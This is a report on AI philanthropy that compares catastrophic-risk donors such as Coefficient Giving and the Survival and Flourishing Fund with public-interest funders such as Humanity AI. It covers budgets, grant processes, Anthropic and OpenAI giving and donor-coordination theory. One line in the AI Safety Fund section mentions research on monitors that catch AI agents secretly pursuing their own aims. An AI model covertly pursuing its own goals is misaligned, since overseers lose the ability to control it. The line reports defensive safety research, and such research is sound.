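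Technical research seems to receive a little under half of Coefficient's AI money. Berger's letter gives the figure as $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. Training grants are usually smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists about $1 million in 2025 for a program of that name, which teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical alignment jobs. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and now also makes grants, received $25.6 million over three years.

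Coefficient also funds policy work. In a call that closed in January 2026, listed as *Request for Proposals*, it invited projects on law, international coordination and technical tools for governing AI. Public-interest funders support the same professions, but this call's stated purpose was to reduce catastrophic risks, so a lawyer studying hiring discrimination by algorithms would probably have needed another funder.

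### The other donors

The smaller donors differ mostly in whose money they give and how much of the grant selection they do themselves. The amounts below come mainly from the bulletin, and several are its own estimates.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026, expected | How it chooses grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Staff research and some open calls |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds |
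| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Outside evaluators and the S-Process |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | Mostly staff research |
| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | $100 million | Pools money from more than a dozen donors |
| Future of Life Institute | $7 million | No figure | A few selected grants and a program for online creators |

The 2026 figures are uncertain, especially Longview's. The $200 million comes from hiring material that Longview has since taken down. An earlier edition of the bulletin gave a full-year estimate of about $354 million, calculated by doubling the increase in a total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Both the $200 million and the $354 million are guesses. Longview also advises on nuclear weapons policy, and the $75 million it reported directing in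 2025 covers all its causes.

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on AI misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems. Its $100 million also has to cover animal welfare and what it calls "reason & democracy", so only part of the money will go to AI.

The Astralis Foundation funds safety and governance work in Europe and Asia, including China. It and Macroscopic have offered about $10 million for projects on how "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China, can influence AI. Its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* argues that AI is more likely to be safe and broadly beneficial if more democratic countries shape it. Many public-interest funders would agree, even if they would prioritize different projects.

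In 2025 the Future of Life Institute made eight grants totaling $7.08 million, a small sum next to the $665 million donation it received in 2021. The largest grant was $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Another $1.95 million went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name includes both fields, and $1 million went to HITRECORD, the creative company founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The institute also runs its own campaigns, so its grants are only part of its spending.

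### One portfolio in detail

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes enough about its grants to show what a catastrophic-risk donor funds. In its unusual selection method, the S-Process, each evaluator states how valuable successive amounts of money would be to an applicant. For example, the first $100,000 might be worth a great deal and the next $100,000 much less. Jaan Tallinn, the only funder in 2025, similarly stated how much he valued deferring to each evaluator. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the money, the evaluators revised their numbers after talking to each other, and Tallinn made some final adjustments.

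An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund can win a grant without the whole panel's approval. Twelve evaluators took part in 2025, and the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes many grants that only one of the three evaluator tracks recommended. A fund whose members must agree on each grant would have rejected some of those projects.

The fund recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants. By sorting the recipients according to their websites, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity, with small amounts for subjects like fertility and longevity. Dividing the AI grants further takes more judgment, because nearly all of them are for general support. A rough division by each recipient's main work looks like this:

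| Kind of work | Approximate total | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, law and public debate | $12–16 million | AI Futures Project, $2 million; AI Policy Institute, $1.6 million; RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, $1 million |
| Technical research | $5–7 million | Palisade Research, $1.1 million; FAR AI, $919,000; METR, $548,000 |
| Training | $2 million | PIBBSS, $1 million; MATS, $289,000; AI Safety Camp, $200,000 |

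The rest of the AI money went mostly to journalism, forecasting and shared services such as offices and websites. The figures are ranges because some organizations are hard to classify. The AI Futures Project writes forecasts that it hopes will influence policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which got $1.6 million, used to do technical research but now mainly argues in public for halting the most dangerous AI development. Even if the institute is counted as a research group, policy still received more money than research.

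This fund's "AI safety" money is not only for computer scientists. Much of the work it supports, from drafting laws to paying journalists, will be familiar to public-interest funders, though the dangers that work is meant to prevent usually won't be. Coefficient, with its $157 million for technical research, leans more toward laboratories.

When the fund announced the $34.33 million, applicants had received only $6.15 million of it, through Speculation Grants, which are quick awards made before the main decision. Another $9.7 million, or 28% of the total, was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. The pledges are partly meant to make grantees less dependent on him.

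The 2026 main round was nearly twice as large, at $63.13 million for 115 grants. The fund had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million. For the first time, the round had a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz, who is providing $29.03 million to Tallinn's $34.10 million. The round went less smoothly, and the head of the company that runs the process wrote of "backlash from some Evaluators" and delayed decisions. The next section covers the Fairness Track, one of the round's three tracks, which overlaps with public-interest concerns.

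Tallinn and Moskovitz are also paying into Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a similar process and lets several funders split the cost of a grant. Funders commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time. Its organizers expected to distribute about $45 million in the first round. A public-interest foundation could in principle use something like it to share the cost of a single project without adopting the other donors' priorities. It isn't clear that a catastrophic-risk funder could do the same through Humanity AI's common pool.

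### How the two groups' budgets compare

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. Coefficient's $409 million in 2025 was about four times that amount, and its plan for 2026 is about ten times. Adding the other safety donors in the bulletin, except the OpenAI Foundation, raises the 2026 ratio to about 16.

These ratios are misleading. The $409 million includes career grants and academic work with no special link to AI, and Humanity AI is only part of public-interest giving. MacArthur also supports Current AI, and Siegel, Ford and others make technology grants that they may not count toward the pledge. Nobody has published a total for these foundations that is comparable to Coefficient's.

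Timing is another difficulty. Coefficient's $68 million commitment to Epoch AI counts entirely toward 2026, though Epoch will spend it over three years. Suppose Coefficient's grantees spread every commitment evenly over three years. In 2026 they would spend a third of the commitments from 2024 ($168 million), 2025 ($351 million) and 2026 (a planned $1 billion), or about $506 million. That is five times Humanity AI's yearly average. If public-interest foundations spent another $100 million a year outside the coalition, the ratio would fall to about two and a half.

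The same caution applies to Humanity AI, whose $100 million a year is an average of pledged funding. Only about $28 million in grants has become public so far. Comparing only announced grants would make the gap much wider, but the difference would mostly reflect how quickly each side publishes its grants.

Money can also be counted twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot, which gives to individuals, and Resolution's grant includes a small budget for grants to others. Moskovitz's $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund may or may not be in Coefficient's total. According to the bulletin, such overlaps are unlikely to change the overall picture much, which is probably right because Coefficient is so dominant.

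Catastrophic-risk funders have considerably more money for AI than ethics funders do, probably at least two or three times as much and possibly far more. Ten percent of Coefficient's planned spending for 2026 would match what Humanity AI spends in an average year. If Coefficient gave that much to a shared fund, it would be the largest donor by far, and the foundations would have to ask how much of the fund they still controlled. The gap may be smaller, or even reversed, in particular fields. For example, little of the safety money goes to unions or artists.

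### Anthropic's shares

A much larger sum may be on its way from people and institutions that own parts of AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 18, 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out three channels of giving linked to the company:

| Channel | Estimated value | How firm it is | When shares could be sold |
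|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has put in 846.8 million shares | No timetable for giving |
| Employee pledges and the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Employees have pledged shares, which Anthropic matches | For many employees, spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Revocable and not legally binding | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

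The Public Benefit Fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that this form lets it give to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Its board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set level.

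About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the donation program. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. Employees have pledged about $23 billion, and the match would add roughly $53 billion. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, until about mid-May 2027, though the restriction could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Even then, the money may not reach charities quickly, because many donors use donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

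Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided who will receive the money or when, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell most of the shares.

Compared with these billions, very little money has demonstrably reached nonprofits. Anthropic has promised $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits through 2027 and has paid out the first $500,000, to recipients including a food bank and a winter shelter. It has also committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to Claude Corps, which pays for people early in their careers to spend time at nonprofits and help them use AI. It has already paid $40 million to Public First Action, a group that advocates for AI safeguards, but as political spending rather than charity.

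Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may not belong on the catastrophic-risk side, even though several of the company's founders have long had ties to effective altruism. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* recounts how Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, then doctoral students, spent a car ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. But Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. The only use it has named is AI's effect on workers, which is a public-interest subject.

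Giving by Anthropic's employees is harder to predict, because each decides separately. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the main routes for the new money. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that it had "basically no idea" how much Anthropic's employees would give through it. Some employees will probably choose malaria nets or animal welfare, two other popular causes in effective altruism.

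Berger roughly estimated that giving linked to Anthropic and OpenAI would total $40 billion a year if donors spent 10% of their new charitable assets annually. One percent of that would be $400 million, about what Coefficient's two public funds gave in 2025.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board and owns about 26% of the company, a stake that Olson valued at about $130 billion. The company also gives money separately from the foundation, including the $7.5 million for outside researchers described in its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

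The OpenAI Foundation has three main programs: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. AI resilience covers defenses against biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Most of this work would fit Coefficient Giving's priorities, and Coefficient's CEO, Alexander Berger, acknowledges the overlap. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board.

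The OpenAI Foundation's civil-society grants are very different. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 community nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, DC, averaging about $307,000 each. This is the second round of the People-First AI Fund, which began with another $50 million in 2025. JustFix, in New York, is exploring tools to help renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction. The Nashville Jazz Workshop wants to make its concert archive searchable, and Honolulu Civil Beat uses AI to search public records about the state legislature.

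Humanity AI also wants to help renters, artists and local reporters, but its approach differs from that of the People-First AI Fund. The People-First AI Fund helps nonprofits explore uses of AI, and they can choose any company's products or none. Humanity AI's open call also welcomes communities that want to keep AI out, so a group campaigning against surveillance software would fit that call much better than it would fit the People-First AI Fund.

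According to a September report cited in the bulletin, the foundation had committed $815 million across all programs and disbursed nearly $200 million. In June it was completing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November 1 it still hadn't published a list of them, so far more information is public about the jazz archives than about the safety work.

The foundation doesn't fit either group. Sorting donors by the aim of most of their AI grants works well enough for Ford or Coefficient, but the foundation hasn't published the breakdown this would require, and the answer might change from year to year. It makes more sense to sort its programs one by one, and to do the same with Anthropic's fund once it starts giving. Donors whose wealth is in an AI company's shares also have a conflict of interest that endowed foundations mostly lack, which a later section covers. Astralis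 has already decided not to take money from major AI companies or their employees, which rules out much of this new wealth.

Holding the money in company shares also makes it less dependable. At the closing price on November 23, the Public Benefit Fund, the employee pledges and the match were together worth about $144 billion, $12 billion less than an estimate made four days earlier. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. If so, the older and newer safety donors could run short at the same time. MacArthur and Ford would also lose money in a stock market crash, but their endowments didn't come from AI companies, so a grantee funded by both groups would be somewhat better protected.

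## Where the two groups already pay for the same work

None of Humanity AI's first 12 grantees, which the Ford Foundation announced in May 2026, are among the organizations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for grants in 2025. There is still no overlap after adding MacArthur's aligned grants, which bring the public-interest side to 17 organizations, and the about 80 grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

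These lists cover only a small part of either group's giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.33 million is about 6% of what catastrophic-risk donors gave in 2025, and the grants awarded so far from Humanity AI's pool are an even smaller share of the coalition's pledge. Shared grantees are more likely to appear among the 232 grants Coefficient Giving made from its two public funds in 2025, or among the many grants that Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar have made on their own. A complete comparison would have to cover all of these funders' grant databases.

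Searching by name can also miss shared grantees. Small groups often receive money through another charity, so the legal recipient may have a completely different name. The 2024 grant to what is now the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism went to the Players Philanthropy Fund. The advocacy group Encode, called Encode Justice that year, received its money through the March On Foundation. With universities, a name search can produce false matches. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $365,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for the work of computer scientist Emma Pierson, and Humanity AI has said it intends to support the Berkeley Labor Center. A search for "Berkeley" would report a match, but the two projects have little in common except a university.

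### One small match and four possible ones

Foxglove, a legal campaign group that has backed Amazon workers, has received money from both groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $5,000 for it in 2024, and the European AI & Society Fund, which some of Humanity AI's members have supported, gave it €160,000 in January 2026. These grants hardly amount to cooperation, since they came about a year apart and $5,000 doesn't buy much legal work.

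Four other organizations do work that could plausibly appeal to both groups. Tarbell trains and supports reporters who cover AI. Encode began as a youth movement and campaigns for AI laws. The Center for Humane Technology became known for criticizing addictive social media, and the Partnership on AI brings companies together with their critics. The confirmed grants are:

| Organization | Catastrophic-risk donors | Public-interest donors |
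|---|---|---|
| Foxglove | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024: $5,000 | European AI & Society Fund, 2026: €160,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024: $520,000; 2025: $783,000 | None confirmed |
| Encode | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024: $50,000; 2025: $516,000 | None confirmed |
| Center for Humane Technology | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025: $468,000 | None confirmed |
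| Partnership on AI | None confirmed | Ford, 2023 and 2025: $550,000; Humanity AI, 2026: $500,000 |

A search of every foundation's records may well fill some of the gaps marked "none confirmed." Two more candidates appear on none of the lists compared here: Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on AI policy, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say over AI.

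A public-interest foundation could use a matching pledge to create a shared grantee without negotiating with anyone. The $783,000 for Tarbell includes a pledge by Jaan Tallinn to match outside donations dollar for dollar, up to $200,000, if they arrived by June 30, 2026. A MacArthur grant to Tarbell would have brought in the same amount from Tallinn. Other pledges match at a lower rate. The Centre for the Governance of AI gets 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it must raise nearly $2.8 million elsewhere to collect its full $696,000. The pledges won't necessarily bring the two groups together, because the published terms mention only outside donations, and money from Coefficient would presumably count just as money from Ford would.

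### How the S-Process turns opinions into grants

The closest thing to a test of whether a catastrophic-risk donor would fund ethics work is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track. Its results are hard to interpret without knowing the S-Process in more detail:

1. An organization applies and is considered for a quick Speculation Grant. About 40 people, chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund, can approve these, and each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. A Speculation Grant guarantees the applicant a place in the main round. An evaluator can also add an applicant directly, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls this rare.
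2. Evaluators skim all the proposals, rate their interest in each from 0 to 4, and divide up the ones that need a closer look. There were about 120 proposals in 2025 and 200 in 2026. Each evaluator in 2026 had to form an opinion on at least 50.
3. Evaluators enter the value of each further dollar to an applicant as a curve, which they can revise after discussion.
4. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, and the software uses both sets to work out how much money each evaluator controls and where it goes.
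5. The software also averages all the evaluators' curves, with equal weight for each person, and treats the result as one more evaluator.
6. Each applicant's recommended grant, before any final adjustment by the donor, is the sum of what the tracks and this artificial evaluator would give it.

In 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI got $7,000 from the Freedom Track, $318,000 from the Fairness Track, $431,000 from the artificial evaluator and nothing from the Main Track, for a total of $756,000.

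The tracks therefore don't have fixed budgets. The fund publishes an estimate for each beforehand, but the actual amount depends on how the evaluators draw their curves and how much the donor trusts them. A small total for the fairness track could mean that Tallinn gave its evaluators little weight, that they saw few applications they liked, or that they drew cautious curves.

Evaluators may well draw cautious curves. *SFF is very suboptimal*, an essay by one of the 2026 evaluators, describes a colleague whose curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague raised some of them after the author objected. Another evaluator, who may have been that colleague, replied that the numbers made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the essay. According to the author, most evaluators had never made grants before and got little training.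 The fund's staff disputed several other details, such as how much of the work evaluators had to do, and said they would interview evaluators after the round.

Since 2026 the S-Process has also handled two donors, who can put different amounts into the same grant. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $4,000 from Tallinn and $26,000 from Dustin Moskovitz for a conference on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics. A public-interest foundation could in principle join as a third donor and give most of its weight to the fairness evaluators. It would control its own money and see what the other donors' evaluators thought.

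### What the fairness evaluators funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund created its Fairness and Freedom tracks in 2024. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) calls a society fair when arbitrary facts about people don't decide their chances in life, at least where this is avoidable, and free when people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. The fund thinks AI could help or harm both values, and that protecting them will also reduce future risks to humanity.

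Each of these values tends to be championed by either the left or the right, so a panel looking for bipartisan agreement may neglect both, even if everyone would benefit from them. The fund therefore gave each value its own track, with evaluators who especially care about it. It says the tracks are not meant to support left-wing or right-wing politics in general.

The Fairness Track had three evaluators in 2025. Irene Solaiman has led policy work at the AI company Hugging Face. She had also served in 2024, when she was the only fairness evaluator named publicly. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár are academics who have written together about broadening the field of AI safety. All three know both fields, so they were probably more open to safety work than a typical public-interest program officer.

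| Round | Recommended by fairness evaluators | Fund's estimate for the track | Whole round | Fairness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.26 million | $1–3 million | $19.01 million | 12% |
| 2025 | $1.8 million | $2–4 million | $34.33 million | 5% |
| 2026 | $8.02 million | $2–4 million | $63.13 million | 13% |

The 2024 grants look most like public-interest grantmaking. Seven of the 14 organizations that the fairness evaluators chose got no money from any other track or from the artificial evaluator. Together they received $1.45 million, or 64% of the track's total. The seven were Foxglove, Pierson's work at Berkeley, Brown University's AI Governance Lab ($326,000), the Basis Research Institute ($296,000), the law-reform charity JUSTICE ($258,000), and two university projects, one in Rhode Island and one at Vanderbilt.

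None of the seven had a Speculation Grant, although nearly every other recipient that year did. Presumably an evaluator who knew their field sought them out and added them directly. The usual route, staffed by people from Tallinn's circle, might have missed them.

None of the seven appears in the 2025 results. That year the fairness evaluators funded 21 organizations, but only three had no other support: the AI & Democracy Foundation ($195,000), Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell ($170,000) and a collaboration between the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and a cybersecurity center ($141,000). Those three received 28% of the track's money. The largest sum went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and FAR AI, which does technical safety research, got as much as the Cornell lab. By a rough count, about $1.2 million of the track's $1.8 million went to organizations that work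 mainly on the safety or governance of advanced AI.

So the track drifted toward the fund's usual grantees within a year. It isn't clear why, but some of the evaluators may have changed, and the 2024 recipients may not have applied again. Past grantees have to reapply each round, and according to *SFF is very suboptimal*, nobody at the fund is responsible for following an organization from year to year. A foundation with a program officer for each field would be less likely to lose touch with a grantee like JUSTICE.

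Applicants' own labels aren't very informative. In 2025 applicants could flag their proposals for fairness, freedom or both, and those flagged at least partly for fairness received $14.3 million, or 42% of the round. The fairness evaluators recommended only an eighth of that amount. Many safety organizations probably ticked the fairness box because doing so had no downside.

The Freedom Track has grown much faster, from $3.29 million in 2024 to $13.99 million in 2025 and $31.22 million in 2026. Its largest grants in 2025 went to two established safety organizations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PIBBSS, so the track too seems to be largely another way to fund safety.

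The fairness evaluators' $8.02 million in 2026 was more than four times their 2025 total. This could be a move toward ethics work, but the total alone doesn't show whether the money went to university labs and rights groups, as in 2024, or mostly to safety organizations, as in 2025.

It is also unclear how many ethics organizations applied, because the fund publishes its grantees but not the applicants it turned down. In 2025, evaluators considered about 120 proposals and recommended 88 grants, so an applicant that reached them had roughly a 70% chance of getting some funding. Groups like AI Now and Data & Society are therefore probably missing from the list of grantees because they never reached the evaluators, not because the evaluators rejected them.

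Some obstacles may deter such groups. *SFF is very suboptimal* calls the application exceptionally long, though a commenter used to applying for US government health research grants found it easy by comparison. Decisions come about five months after the deadline. The essay also reports new policies meant to keep "advocacy" projects from taking a large share of the money, and much of public-interest groups' work is advocacy.

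The 2026 round also had a check after the evaluators' work. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, can refuse to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. That year it asked nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names four: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. None is an AI ethics group, though the five anonymous members might include one. Their advice wasn't binding, and nothing suggests it blocked an ethics grant. Still, an ethics organization might reasonably hesitate to apply if safety organizations could privately advise against its grant.

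### The AI Safety Fund

The Fairness Track uses money from catastrophic-risk funders for work that ethics specialists choose. In the AI Safety Fund, Packard, a public-interest foundation, helped pay for research on catastrophic risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Packard and Tallinn among the backers, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and four AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). The Forum doesn't say how much of the fund's roughly $10 million each backer gave, so Packard's share may have been small.

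The fund's second group of grantees received more than $5 million for 11 projects, which the fund chose from over 100 proposals. That is an average of at least $455,000. Most of the projects test or monitor the most capable AI systems:

- Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims.
- SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm.
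- The California Institute of Technology is developing ways to detect protein-based biological threats.
- Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI.

No project title mentions discrimination, jobs or culture. Packard joined a fund with a safety agenda, and the grants don't seem to have changed to reflect the concerns of Humanity AI's members.

Three of the 11 grantees, Apollo, FAR AI and SecureBio, have also received grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They are shared grantees in a loose sense, because Packard's money and Tallinn's were mixed in the same pool. The University of Toronto is also on both lists, but apparently for different projects.

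The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, managed the AI Safety Fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, which the four companies founded, took over the fund. An association of the companies that make AI models then controlled the money for independent tests of those models. A foundation that cares about corporate accountability would probably want to rule out such a change before joining a similar fund.

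The *AI safety funder bulletin* dates the fund's latest grants to December 2025, finds none in 2026 and concludes that the fund seems to be winding down. The Forum says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. Once that money is spent, this link between Packard and Tallinn will end unless they find another project to support together.

### Which kinds of work attract both groups

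Journalism has the broadest appeal, because donors who disagree about which AI risk is worst can still want more reporters who understand the technology. The Pulitzer Center has $1.5 million from MacArthur and Humanity AI to support reporting on AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended $1.3 million for Tarbell over two rounds. Tarbell and FAR AI are the only organizations that won money from the fund's Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks in both 2024 and 2025. In the grants that are easy to find, though, the two groups have so far backed different newsrooms and training programs.

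Both groups also pay for research on AI and world politics. Humanity AI has funded the Council on Foreign Relations, and MacArthur is paying AI Now to work on national security. Among the catastrophic-risk funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1 million for a center at RAND in 2025 and $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab.

Both groups also fund public participation. The fairness evaluators' $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation is much less than Humanity AI's $3 million for AI Civics, the project to give communities a say over AI.

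The overlap is less complete for audits. MacArthur pays for audits of how AI affects people, while the AI Safety Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly support tests for dangerous abilities. Both kinds of tester need access to companies' systems and the freedom to publish what they find, so a project that secured these for all outside researchers could appeal to both groups of funders. Projects that test for only one kind of harm will find it harder to attract both.

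In these lists, the money for whistleblower support comes from catastrophic-risk funders, although the work should appeal to both groups because it helps hold companies to account. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $251,000 in 2025 for OAISIS, which helps people inside AI companies raise concerns, and a German foundation that funds AI safety work has supported the AI Whistleblower Initiative. None of the 17 public-interest grantees received its money specifically for whistleblowers.

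Nearly all of the $516,000 that the youth advocacy group Encode received in 2025 came from the freedom evaluators. The fairness evaluators gave nothing to Encode or the Center for Humane Technology. Both organizations might well interest a public-interest foundation, but the Main and Freedom tracks chose them. A catastrophic-risk donor's "fairness" money may therefore not be the best place for a foundation to start looking for partners.

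Public-interest funders pay for most work on labor, the arts and schools. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 and 2025 lists include no union or arts organization, and the nearest exception elsewhere is the Future of Life Institute's $1 million for the creative company HITRECORD. Technical alignment research and biosecurity depend almost entirely on catastrophic-risk donors, with Packard's contribution to the AI Safety Fund the main exception. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from making dangerous organisms, received a $1.5 million recommendation in 2025, and the public-interest grants include nothing comparable.

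## What theory says about dividing, sharing and separating grants

The two groups may back different journalism projects because they know different journalists. Economists would suggest another possible reason. When two donors both benefit from a piece of work, each has an incentive to let the other pay for it.

### Why donors underfund what they both want

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Reporting on AI companies is a public good for donors too, since MacArthur benefits from a good investigation that Jaan Tallinn paid for. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) studied what happens when each person decides alone how much to give toward such a good. They proved that there is only one outcome in which nobody could do better by changing their own gift, and found that a small shift of wealth between givers leaves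 the total given unchanged.

In an invented example, two foundations each have 15 units of money. Each divides its budget between its own programs and a shared project, then scores the result by multiplying what it spent on its own programs by the total the project received. A foundation acting alone does best when those two amounts are equal. So each keeps 10 and gives 5, the project gets 10, and each scores 100. If they had agreed to give 7.5 each, the project would have received 15 and both would have scored 112.5.

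Suppose the first foundation has 18 units and the second has 12. The first gives 8 and the second gives 2, so the project still gets 10. But with budgets of 24 and 6, the first gives 12 and the second gives nothing. Making givers' incomes more equal can therefore reduce the total they give, a result that *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among the 1986 paper's surprises. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) reviews research finding that with a large number of potential givers, only the richest contributes.

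Coefficient Giving's AI budget is much larger than Humanity AI's, so this theory predicts that Coefficient would pay for nearly all of any work the two valued equally. The grants to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism fit that prediction, since all the confirmed ones come from catastrophic-risk donors, but the pattern would be the same if the foundations had never considered Tarbell.

Who decides first also matters. In the example with equal budgets, suppose the first foundation irrevocably commits all 15 units to its own programs before the second chooses. The project then receives only the second foundation's 7.5 units, instead of 10. The first foundation's score rises to 112.5, and the second's falls to 56.25. Varian showed more generally that people who give in turn provide less of a public good than people who give at the same time.

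Donors who agree about a charity can also have trouble coordinating, as Holden Karnofsky described in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014). Alice and Bob each want to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to pay, they can spend their own money elsewhere, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. Each might also give to a second choice because they expect the other to pay, in which case, as Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* points out, their shared favorite gets nothing.

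Karnofsky answered that Alice and Bob should be honest and pay half each. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, tried something similar when a donor told it in confidence about a planned $1 million gift to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise about $6.3 million in all, while the donor would have supported a total of up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had responded by recommending that other donors give $1 million less, the gift would have added nothing to the $6.3 million. If the donor had stayed quiet and given at the last minute, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between the two outcomes.

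*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that splitting treats other donors as adversaries before they have done anything wrong, and that it overlooks how much bigger one donor may be than the rest. Michelle Hutchinson, a commenter on GiveWell's post, thought Alice could fill the gap while Bob funded the next-best charity they could find together, but she noted that this requires similar values. Coefficient might give the money it saves on a shared grant to an alignment lab, while Ford might give its savings to a labor group. Each would much prefer that the other paid, so the giver's dilemma is probably worse between these two groups of funders than it was among GiveWell's donors.

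### Sharing a grant

Suppose a catastrophic-risk donor and a public-interest donor have 10 units each. A unit that a donor spends on its own cause is worth 1 to that donor and nothing to the other. A unit spent on shared work, such as protection for whistleblowers, is worth 0.7 to each of them. The table shows what each donor gets, with the catastrophic-risk donor's result first.

| | Public-interest donor funds shared work | Public-interest donor funds its own cause |
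|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic-risk donor funds shared work** | 14 and 14 | 7 and 17 |
| **Catastrophic-risk donor funds its own cause** | 17 and 7 | 10 and 10 |

Both donors do better by sharing than by staying apart. But each gains 3 by moving its money back to its own cause, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each make the best choice for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

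Meetings, compromises or damage to someone's reputation can also make joint funding less effective. If they reduce its value by a share *c*, each donor gets 14 × (1 − *c*), which is more than 10 as long as *c* is below 2/7, or about 29%. This limit depends heavily on how much the donors value the shared work. If they value it at 0.6 a unit instead of 0.7, the limit falls to 1/6, and at 0.5 they gain nothing by cooperating even if *c* is zero.

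Donors who expect to meet again have more reason to keep their word. Suppose they decide once a year, and a donor that is let down never cooperates again. Defecting gains a donor 3 units this year but loses it 4 in every later year, so it does better by keeping its word if it values next year's results at least 43% as much as this year's. If joint funding wastes 20% of the money, the threshold rises to 79%. A funder who thinks the next two or three years will decide how AI turns out may expect too few future rounds for the later losses to outweigh the immediate gain.

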